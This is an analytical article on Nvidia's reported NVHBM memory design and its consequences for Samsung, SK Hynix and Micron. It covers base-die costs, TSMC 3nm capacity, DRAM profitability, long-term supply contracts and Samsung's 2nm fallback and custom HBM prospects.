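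Suppliers also differ in how they bond the stacked dies. TrendForce reported in September 2025 that the major HBM makers were considering hybrid bonding for 16-layer HBM4 and had confirmed it for 20-layer HBM5. Hybrid bonding makes the stack thinner and reduces signal loss. Samsung's published results on heat are encouraging, but laboratory results are a poor predictor of yields in mass production.

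The companies' statements don't show who is ahead in these areas. SK Hynix says its yields in both chipmaking and stacking are among the industry's best. Samsung's most impressive yield claim on its October call was for the 4nm base die, the one part it would lose under NVHBM. 권's account of the call contains no comparable claim about the 1c core dies.

Nvidia would probably split its orders based on capacity and delivery once all three suppliers have qualified. SK Hynix expects its M15X factory in Cheongju to reach full output by the end of 2026. Samsung plans to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip division this year, although that figure also covers the foundry. Samsung warned that HBM4E and HBM5 core dies are larger than their predecessors and need more metal wiring, so each wafer will yield fewer of them.

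### Whom the 1c requirement favours

The other half of Nvidia's reported request suits Samsung better. Samsung has been shipping 1c core dies in HBM4 since February 2026, so it has had months of mass production to find defects and see how the dies behave in a stack.

A requirement for 1c also prevents SK Hynix from repeating its cautious approach to HBM4, where it could use a mature DRAM process and accept a less advanced product. For NVHBM it would need good 1c yields, and HBM would compete with server and phone memory for 1c wafers. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*, reports that SK Hynix is moving its ordinary DRAM production to 1c as well.

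The advantage probably won't last. In March, before any report of Nvidia's request, TrendForce relayed that SK Hynix was expected to move to 1c for HBM4E. If NVHBM reaches Nvidia's GPUs in 2028, SK Hynix will have had about two years to learn what Samsung learned with HBM4. Samsung's early start helps most in the first qualification round, when a supplier delayed by a few months can lose a large part of the initial orders.

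The requirement may also have made Nvidia's request easier for Samsung to accept, because no supplier got everything it wanted. Nvidia was asking SK Hynix and Micron to change their DRAM and Samsung to change its foundry.

### SK Hynix and Micron at TSMC

SK Hynix gives up the least, because it has worked with TSMC on base dies since 2024 and was considering the 3nm process before NVHBM existed. *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행"* (박, 2026) reports that SK Hynix told investors in October it was working closely with major customers on custom HBM, but does not name them. The company also described itself as the preferred supplier to its main customers, a position that Samsung's HBM4 had begun to threaten.

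Its reported interest in Intel, which Hsiao described in September, makes sense as a way to avoid depending on TSMC for every base die. TSMC's 3nm lines are full, and a memory maker cannot ship a stack without a base die, however many core dies it has. Samsung faces the same risk, but it has its own foundry as an alternative.

Micron, which had chosen TSMC for HBM4E, may gain the most from the common die. In January, TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet B!z Watch, reported that observers generally saw Micron as behind in custom HBM and considered its in-house base die a structural disadvantage. With NVHBM, Nvidia would supply the controller design and TSMC the manufacturing process, so Micron would not have to catch up in logic.

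Micron's DRAM and stacking already seem competitive. Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026) puts the bandwidth of its 12-layer HBM4 at more than 2.8 terabytes per second and reports that the company has sent customers samples of a 48-gigabyte, 16-layer version. Micron's main limit is size. With less than a fifth of the HBM market, it could not replace either Korean company soon.

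All three would also be buying from the same TSMC lines. SK Hynix is an established customer there, while Samsung competes with TSMC. This difference shouldn't matter if Nvidia reserves the wafers and shares out the dies. But if each memory maker orders its own, Samsung could be last in line, and it would have to reveal to a rival how many stacks it plans to build.

### What the base die is worth

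How much Samsung loses depends first on the base die's share of the stack's value. A widely repeated figure puts the base die's cost at three to four times that of a core die. The figure appeared, without a source, in a headline on the technology site Wccftech on 31 August 2026. *With The HBM Base Die Costing 3-4x As Much As The Core* (NewMaxx, 2026) reposted that headline.

If a core die costs 1 and the base die costs *r*, the base die's share of the die cost in a stack of *n* core dies is

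share = r ÷ (r + n)

| Base die compared with a core die | 12 core dies | 8 core dies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as expensive | 20% | 27% |
| 4 times as expensive | 25% | 33% |

Other estimates make the lower ratio plausible. If stacking costs nothing, Business Post's upper estimate of 20 percent for SK Hynix corresponds to a ratio of 3 in a 12-layer stack, and TechInsights' 15 percent corresponds to about 2.1. If stacking and testing account for a quarter of the total cost, 15 percent of the total is 20 percent of the die cost, and the ratio is 3 again. Both estimates are for HBM4. NVHBM's 3nm die, which includes a controller, should cost more, so a ratio of 4 would not be surprising.

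Suppose, as an invented example, that the core dies in a 12-layer stack cost 12, the base die costs 4, and Samsung normally sells a stack for twice the cost of its dies.

| Samsung's choice | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the base die itself | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Accepts, and buys the base die from TSMC for 6 | 32 | 18 | 14 |
| Accepts, and Nvidia supplies the base die | 24 | 12 | 12 |
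| Refuses, and leaves the DRAM capacity idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Samsung accepts TSMC's base die, it keeps between 75 and 88 percent of the profit it would have made with its own, whereas refusing would lose it all of that profit. On these figures, the decision is easy. The result would be similar for an 8-layer stack, where Samsung would keep at least two-thirds of the profit.

The example leaves out stacking and testing, which add costs but which Samsung can also charge for, so its share of the work is larger than the die costs suggest. Some of HBM4's price also reflected the better base die. In *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025), TrendForce expected a higher price premium than for HBM3E, partly because some suppliers were switching to logic base dies. Nvidia may be unwilling to pay Samsung that part of the premium for a die that Nvidia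 designed. The table also doesn't put a price on the signal that turning to TSMC sends to Samsung Foundry's other customers.

The last row is the least realistic, because Samsung would not leave DRAM capacity idle during a shortage. It would make something else, and ordinary DRAM has recently been very profitable. In the second quarter of 2026, ordinary DRAM prices rose much faster than HBM prices, according to Counterpoint figures in 钛媒体's *机构：美光DRAM市场份额紧追SK海力士，位列第三*, and SK Hynix lost share of the DRAM market because it had concentrated on HBM. *The Bandwidth Tax*, from the investor blog bepresearch, quotes Micron's chief executive as confirming that the company's margins on other memory were higher than on HBM.

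A rough calculation shows how tempting it is to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. A 36-gigabyte HBM stack holds 288 gigabits. On the densities that Patel and colleagues give for SK Hynix's chips, the same area of silicon would hold about 530 gigabits of ordinary DRAM. That would be worth about $1,000 at the average third-quarter price of $1.90 per gigabit given by 凤凰网. An HBM stack would have to sell for more than that to be as profitable, because it also needs a base die, bonding and more testing.

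HBM is becoming more attractive again. SK Hynix said its 2027 contracts fully reflect HBM4's higher value and that the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow considerably. For the fourth quarter of 2026, TrendForce forecasts price rises of 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 percent for all DRAM including HBM, which implies that HBM is raising the average. Still, refusing Nvidia would have cost Samsung much less in 2026 than in an ordinary year.

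### The reported move to eight layers

The 8-layer column matters because Nvidia reportedly wants shorter stacks. In *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年，明年资本开支将"大幅增加"*, 董 (2026) refers to earlier media claims that Nvidia had quietly lowered its bandwidth requirement for HBM4 and replaced some 12-layer stacks with 8-layer ones to ease supply problems. 董 treats the naming of Nvidia as a rumour.

SK Hynix confirmed part of this on its October call, saying that some customers were moving to fewer layers and that its supply plan allowed for a change from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E. It did not name Nvidia in either account of the call, and neither account connects the change with NVHBM. Nvidia is the most likely customer, given how much HBM4 it buys, but nothing so far supports the claim that it asked for 8-layer NVHBM.

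The company says customers want to build more AI accelerators with the HBM they can get. Ninety-six core dies make eight 12-layer stacks or twelve 8-layer stacks. An 8-layer stack stores less, but newer core dies make up some of the difference. If each die's capacity rises from 3 to 4 gigabytes, a stack goes from 36 gigabytes to 32, a drop of 11 percent instead of a third.

Shorter stacks would make Samsung's concession somewhat larger. With eight layers instead of twelve, the same number of core dies would need 50 percent more base dies, so more of the money would go to whoever designs and makes them. TSMC would also have to find 50 percent more 3nm capacity for base dies. But eight layers are easier to bond, which would reduce the advantage of whichever memory maker stacks best.

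### Interchangeable suppliers in a shortage

Wccftech predicted in its headline that NVHBM would let Nvidia capture most of HBM's value and reduce the three memory makers to "commodity status". Counterpoint Research takes a similar view in calmer language. Nvidia owns the design of the layer that now distinguishes one AI accelerator from another, and the memory makers build it to order.

The investor blog Damnang argues almost the opposite, that custom HBM in general makes the memory maker and its customer depend on each other. Memory that contains a customer's circuits cannot be sold to anyone else, and its maker has to work out the specification with the customer from the start of design, so the memory is no longer a commodity.

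This argument is convincing when one supplier makes a part for one customer. With NVHBM, Nvidia would have three suppliers making much the same part, while each supplier could sell it only to Nvidia or to chip designers that use Nvidia's link. A memory maker with unsold NVHBM would therefore be worse off than one with unsold standard HBM. Nvidia and its suppliers would depend on each other only if Nvidia committed to volumes in advance.

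Such commitments have become common. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually run for five years, set a price range and require deposits. Samsung has signed ten and is negotiating ten more. These contracts also limit what sellers can charge. TrendForce says price caps apply to about half of the volume buyers purchase.

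For now, the shortage protects the memory makers more than any product difference could. SK Hynix says its output is effectively sold out through 2029 and customers want more than twice the HBM it can supply. Counterpoint analyst Jeongku Choi says buyers have stopped haggling over prices and now compete for supply.

UBS's forecast suggests that Nvidia could do little with interchangeable suppliers in such a market. If Samsung ships 41 percent of all HBM in 2027, SK Hynix and Micron would have to raise their combined output by about 70 percent to replace it. Replacing Micron would still require Samsung and SK Hynix to produce 25 percent more.

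This may change just as NVHBM arrives. Counterpoint expects most of the large new memory factories to start production in 2028, the year Nvidia plans to launch Feynman. Samsung expects supply to stay tight that year, and SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Both companies made these forecasts about their own market to their own investors, and memory makers have often built too many factories after a boom. TSMC could also become a competitor in memory. 서 (2026), in *엔비디아가 부른 TSMC 'D램 개발'…삼성·SK '메모리 3강' 흔드나*, recalls that TSMC mass-produced ordinary DRAM about 30 years ago, though its reported 3D DRAM plans are far from production.

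The commodity argument is therefore probably wrong about 2027 but could be right about 2030. Once capacity catches up with demand, suppliers using the same base die will have to compete on price, yield and delivery, and not using its own base die would hurt Samsung more then than at any other time.

### Why Samsung would accept anyway

Samsung had unusual bargaining power in October 2026 because its 2027 HBM was sold out, and it could have insisted on using its own foundry for the base dies. The newspaper's sources give no reason for Samsung's decision beyond an internal review, so any explanation is an inference from the company's position.

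Samsung could achieve little by resisting Nvidia alone, because SK Hynix and Micron were moving to TSMC anyway and had good reason to accept Nvidia's terms. If Samsung had refused, Nvidia could have launched NVHBM on schedule with the other two suppliers, though with less volume than it needed. All three suppliers together might have stopped Nvidia from setting the process, but SK Hynix and Micron had no interest in protecting Samsung Foundry.

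Accepting also lets Samsung, once it qualifies, decide each year how much DRAM to turn into NVHBM and how much to sell as something else. If it stayed out and later changed its mind, it would have to design, build and qualify a stack before it could take an order, and its experience with HBM3E showed that this can take a long time. Because NVHBM may not sell in volume until 2028, the profits on ordinary DRAM in 2026 are a poor reason to give it up.

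Qualification should become less risky for Samsung. When its HBM3E was failing Nvidia's tests, the fault could have been in the DRAM, the base die or the stacking, and Samsung was responsible for all three. With NVHBM, Nvidia would have to solve any problem in the controller, and the problem would delay SK Hynix and Micron too. Samsung would be tested mainly on the DRAM and the stacking, and it already mass-produces the core dies Nvidia wants.

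## What Samsung reportedly plans to keep making itself

Samsung will keep making its own base dies for standard HBM and for the custom HBM it makes for customers other than Nvidia, according to Seoul Economic Daily sources cited by Reuters. One unnamed source also told the newspaper that Samsung is assessing whether its own foundry could make NVHBM base dies as a fallback if demand exceeds TSMC's capacity.

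Samsung has not publicly divided its HBM business this way. On the 29 October results call, Jaejune Kim, who runs memory sales, discussed HBM4 and HBM4E in prepared remarks but did not mention custom HBM, according to the Chinese transcript in 东方财富网's *三星电子财报会实录* (2026). Samsung's finance chief, Soon-Cheol Park, said the foundry would speed up its profit growth by producing more at 2nm and 4nm. Samsung uses or plans to use those processes for base dies, but it also makes phone processors and AI chips with them, so the remark only weakly supports the newspaper's account.

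### Standard HBM and the base-die roadmap

Nvidia is a big buyer of the standard HBM that Samsung would keep making. Samsung's 4nm base die is already in the HBM4 stacks for Vera Rubin, and Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026, 권 reports. Samsung plans to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and raise output in the second half. Nvidia's roadmap includes HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, while the GPU most likely to use NVHBM first is due in 2028. Samsung Foundry can therefore expect to make base dies for Nvidia's GPUs for at least another year, whatever happens with NVHBM.

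Hwang Sang-jun, Samsung's head of memory development, gave the clearest public account of the company's plans at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Eyes 2nm Base Die for HBM5, 1d DRAM HBM5E* (2026), Hwang said that HBM4 and HBM4E use 4nm base dies and that HBM5 will move to Samsung Foundry's 2nm process. He also said that HBM5E will use core dies made with 1d DRAM, the generation after 1c, and that the higher cost was unavoidable for HBM to reach its performance targets. Samsung has not yet commercialised 1d.

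In July, Samsung repeated its plan to use 2nm for HBM5. Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung's next AI memory chip leverages its 2nm process*, attributes a speed gain of more than 50 percent to 2nm, but Koo Ja-heum had said only that HBM5 would probably need the extra speed. The core dies and wiring will also have to support it.

Press reports complicate the HBM4E entry. In January, two months before Hwang spoke, the Korean outlet ZDNet reported that Samsung was designing base dies for custom HBM on processes as advanced as 2nm, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Moves Custom HBM Logic Die to 2nm Foundry Process* (2026). In November, another Korean outlet, The Bell, reported that Samsung would offer both standard and custom HBM4E and was developing custom base dies at 2nm and 4nm, depending on the customer, according to a summary in Design & Reuse's *Samsung Reportedly Developing Custom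 HBM4E for Meta, Plans 2nm Base Die Production*.

These accounts agree if Hwang was describing standard HBM4E, which is the natural reading of a roadmap that lists one process per generation. Samsung shipped samples of standard HBM4E in May, so changing its process now would mean restarting qualification.

| Product | Core dies | Base die | Source for the base die |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 1c | Samsung, 4nm | Samsung, in production |
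| Standard HBM4E | 1c | Samsung, 4nm | Hwang, March 2026 |
| Custom HBM4E for other customers | not stated | Samsung, 4nm or 2nm | Press reports, January and November 2026 |
| NVHBM | 1c | TSMC, 3nm | Seoul Economic Daily, October 2026 |
| HBM5 | not stated | Samsung, 2nm | Hwang, March 2026; Koo, July 2026 |

The HBM5 row may already be partly out of date, because Hwang and Koo both spoke before Nvidia announced NVHBM in August. If Nvidia keeps putting its own controller in the base die after Feynman, the HBM5 that Samsung sells to Nvidia will also contain an Nvidia-designed die, and Nvidia will again have a say in who makes it. Samsung's 2nm plan would then apply to HBM5 for other customers. Samsung has not publicly revised the roadmap, and Nvidia has not said what it will do for that generation.

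### Custom HBM for other customers

Samsung has not announced a signed order for custom HBM from any named customer. The evidence ranges from a public agreement with AMD to a list of companies Samsung would like to supply.

AMD's March memorandum with Samsung is a public commitment, but it covers only HBM4. On 3 November, the Maeil Business Newspaper, a South Korean daily, reported a much larger plan, citing industry sources. Samsung would make HBM base dies at its second factory in Taylor, Texas, with AMD taking most of the output and Nvidia some of the rest (Wang, 2026, *Samsung to reportedly make AMD, Nvidia HBM base dies*).

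Radar Digital's *Samsung prepares HBM chip factory for AMD and Nvidia in Texas* (2026), covering the same story, reports that the factory would use a 2nm process and that customers had already committed to all of its capacity. Samsung would install equipment from February 2029 and begin mass production in 2030, combining base dies from Texas with DRAM from South Korea. Samsung did not comment to Reuters on the customers.

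Some of this is hard to believe. Suppose the factory could process only 30,000 wafers a month, the figure Hankyung gave for Samsung's foundry lines at Pyeongtaek. At about 400 base dies per wafer, it would make 144 million dies a year before losses, more than seven times the number of HBM4 stacks that Hankyung's figures imply for Samsung in 2026. If AMD took half, that would be enough for 9 million processors a year with eight stacks each. The HBM market may grow enormously by 2030, but it seems more likely that the factory would also make other chips.

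Samsung also describes the factory more broadly. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 美 테일러 2공장 착공…TSMC도 가세, 파운드리 격전지로*, quotes the company as saying in July that its expansion of advanced capacity was not keeping up with demand, and that it was preparing to start building the second factory at the end of the year. That sounds like general foundry capacity. Construction has reportedly begun, though the source is a building-industry account on LinkedIn. Commitments to a factory more than three years from production are also likely to be looser than ordinary purchase orders.

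The reported order from Nvidia and the Seoul newspaper's story can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A factory that opens in 2030 is too late for the first NVHBM, so the base dies it makes for Nvidia would be for a later generation, or for a backup supply that Nvidia had approved by then. If Nvidia has reserved 2nm base dies in Texas, its preference for TSMC may last only one generation. Like the original request, the reservation has been reported only by one newspaper citing unnamed sources.

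Samsung is developing a custom HBM4E for Meta's in-house AI chips, according to The Bell's sources, and plans to make the base die, which will include functions specific to Meta, on its own 2nm process. Design & Reuse reports that early custom base dies are expected to include memory controllers and die-to-die links. This is the same basic architecture as NVHBM, but without Nvidia's involvement. The Bell's report appeared a month after the Seoul newspaper's and fits the newspaper's claim that Samsung will keep other customers' custom products in-house. Neither Samsung nor Meta appears to have confirmed The Bell's report.

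Much less has been reported about the other companies. ZDNet reported in January that Samsung planned to approach Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI with custom HBM. Google appeared in separate reports that month about the engineers Samsung had assigned to custom projects. In July, Samsung said it was still discussing various kinds of cooperation with Broadcom, a large designer of custom AI chips, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *三星晶圆代工：美国泰勒首座晶圆厂按计划今年投运，二厂年底动工* (2026). Those were foundry talks, and Samsung did not connect them with HBM.

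| Company | Evidence | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Memorandum, March 2026; Maeil Business Newspaper, November 2026 | Public agreement on HBM4; reported base-die orders for 2030 |
| Meta | The Bell, November 2026 | Reported development of custom HBM4E |
| Broadcom | ZDNet, January 2026; Samsung, July 2026 | Reported target for custom HBM; confirmed foundry talks |
| Google | Korean press, January 2026 | Reported target |
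| Amazon | ZDNet, January 2026 | Reported target, and Nvidia's first NVHBM partner |
| OpenAI | ZDNet, January 2026 | Reported target |

Samsung's long-term supply contracts cover memory in general, and Samsung has not named the customers or said how much of the volume is HBM. 권 reports that the contracts now extend beyond data-centre operators to makers of phones, cars and network equipment, and that Samsung wants them to cover 60 to 70 percent of its 2030 capacity.

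### TSMC's capacity and the 2nm fallback

Samsung would need its fallback only if TSMC could not make enough 3nm base dies. TSMC does not publish its capacity for each process, so the evidence is indirect. Its 3nm lines were full in 2026. According to a late November headline on Design & Reuse, wafer prices could rise by up to 20 percent in 2027 and some TSMC customers might have to pay in advance.

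Making the base dies would require many more wafers. According to TrendForce, Hwang said in March that a wafer yields only about 64 of Nvidia's Groq 3 processors, which are each more than 700 square millimetres. A GPU with two dies of that size would use 2/64, or about 3.1 percent, of a wafer. The base dies for its eight memory stacks would use another 8/400, or 2 percent. If all of these chips came from the same lines, switching to 3nm base dies would raise the number of wafers needed for each GPU by almost two-thirds.

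By 2028, Nvidia's main processor dies and its NVHBM base dies may not come from the same lines. Nvidia usually moves its processors to a newer process every generation or two, and if Feynman's main dies leave 3nm, they will free some of the capacity that Rubin uses now. A base die can stay on an older process for longer. TSMC could therefore have more room for NVHBM in 2028 than its full order book in 2026 suggests, especially if it decides early how much capacity to reserve. A shortage is most likely if Nvidia launches NVHBM earlier than planned, or if other customers take up the 3nm lines as soon as Nvidia's processors leave.

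According to 黃, Samsung would make the backup die on its 2nm process. This makes technical sense because the die has to match the speed and power of TSMC's version without exceeding them, and a newer process gives the designers some margin if a circuit turns out slower than they expected. Samsung also plans to use 2nm for HBM5, so the work would be useful even if Nvidia never ordered the backup die.

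Moving the design to 2nm would mean redoing every step after the controller's code, including the layout, analogue circuits, masks and qualification. Neither Samsung nor the newspaper's sources have said how long this would take, but other projects allow a rough estimate. Physical layout takes six or seven months, and manufacturing the first wafers on an advanced process takes another three or four. If stacking and qualification then took six months to a year, the total would be 15 to 23 months. About 19 months passed between the first reports of Samsung's 4nm plan for HBM4, in July 2024, and the first commercial shipments, which is in the middle of that range.

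If Samsung began in January 2027, a 2nm NVHBM die would be ready between April and December 2028. Samsung would therefore have to start this fallback well before anyone knows whether TSMC will run short. Samsung or Nvidia would have to pay for a second design that might never go into production, and Nvidia would have to hand over its controller and test the result. There is no report that Nvidia has agreed to either.

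Meta's custom HBM could shorten the work. If Samsung is already designing a 2nm base die with a controller and a die-to-die link, it will have tested circuits on that process for communicating with its core dies and distributing power. It could reuse those circuits because they don't depend on whose processor the memory connects to. Nvidia's controller and link would still be new, and they are the parts that most need to behave like TSMC's version.

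Samsung would also have to find room on its own lines. If Nvidia wanted 40 million NVHBM stacks a year, roughly twice the HBM4 output that Hankyung's figures imply for Samsung in 2026, the base dies would take about 8,300 wafers a month before losses. A fallback supplying a fifth of them would need about 1,700 wafers a month, or 3,200 if only 52 percent of the dies worked, as in the earlier example of a process with many defects. That isn't much for a large foundry, but Samsung expects its lines at 8nm and below to be more than full in 2027.

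A shortage at TSMC would probably come from the same demand for AI chips that fills Samsung's factories, so the fallback would be needed when it was hardest to provide. The first Taylor factory should help. 권 reports that Samsung intends to start operating it this year and move to full mass production in 2027. But Tesla's AI6 chip also needs capacity there, and the second factory will open too late to help.

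On these estimates, the fallback is realistic as a second source from late 2028, but it would not help with a sudden shortage at launch. It may be more useful in negotiations, because if Samsung could make Nvidia's base die itself, it would have a better argument for a fair share of TSMC's wafers or for a larger role in the next generation.

### Whether the in-house market can last

Even if Samsung keeps every plan the newspaper describes, Nvidia could reduce the number of customers who want a Samsung base die. Nvidia already has Amazon's Annapurna Labs as an NVHBM partner through NVLink Fusion, and Samsung reportedly hoped to sell custom HBM to Amazon, among others.

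MediaTek may matter more than Amazon because it designs chips for other companies. Counterpoint Research reports that Nvidia is investing $3.5 billion in its partnership with MediaTek, and argues that MediaTek will bring NVHBM to customers Nvidia does not deal with directly. Marvell has joined NVLink Fusion too, so Counterpoint counts Broadcom as the only large chip-design house not tied to Nvidia.

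Joining NVLink Fusion does not necessarily mean buying NVHBM. Nvidia describes the programme as a set of parts that partners can draw on, including connection chips, switches and racks, and its announcement does not make the memory a condition of using the rest. A company could use the networking and still order its own base die from Samsung. Marvell has its own custom HBM design, which Samsung publicly supported in 2024. Nvidia can sell NVHBM through the programme, but no outside orders are public yet. MediaTek has not named a customer for the memory, and Annapurna has not named a chip.

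Cost will push smaller designers towards NVHBM. If a custom base die cost $100 million to develop (an invented figure), that would be $10 per stack over 10 million stacks, but $100 per stack over 1 million. A company that needs a million stacks would save a lot by taking a finished design that several memory makers have already qualified. Meta, Google and AMD are large enough to pay for their own, and have reason to, because AMD competes directly with Nvidia and the cloud companies design chips partly to depend on it less.

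Counterpoint's analysis gives a reason to doubt how far that independence goes. The firm argues that the cloud companies insist on owning the compute die, but that Nvidia can sell them almost everything around it. A company that already accepts Nvidia's racks and networking may not object to its memory controller. It is still unclear whether the cloud companies want to control the base die too, and Meta's reported project is the best evidence that at least one of them does. That evidence would be stronger if Meta is also buying the base die to add functions that NVHBM lacks, because a shared design cannot offer every customer something different.

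Broadcom could be Samsung's best opportunity. Counterpoint thinks Broadcom has no base-die product to compete with Nvidia's, and its customers include companies that have chosen not to build around Nvidia's platform. Samsung can supply the base die and the DRAM, and can also manufacture the processor. Samsung and Broadcom were in talks in July. Broadcom could instead choose SK Hynix and TSMC, which have worked together on base dies for longer.

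Samsung's in-house custom business faces threats besides NVHBM. Any customer that puts its own controller in the base die and wants to buy from more than one memory maker will face the same problem as Nvidia. SK Hynix and Micron have both turned to TSMC for advanced base dies, so a customer that wants to use one design with Samsung and either of them has a good reason to choose TSMC too. In September, Hsiao described Samsung pairing its foundry with TSMC for custom HBM and did not limit the arrangement to Nvidia.

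Samsung's in-house custom HBM is therefore safest with customers who will rely mainly on Samsung, or who order enough to pay for two versions of the base die. During a shortage, a customer may accept a single supplier in return for guaranteed volume, which suits Samsung in 2027. Once memory is plentiful again, that customer will want a second supplier to bargain with. Standard HBM doesn't have this weakness because suppliers' base dies don't have to match.
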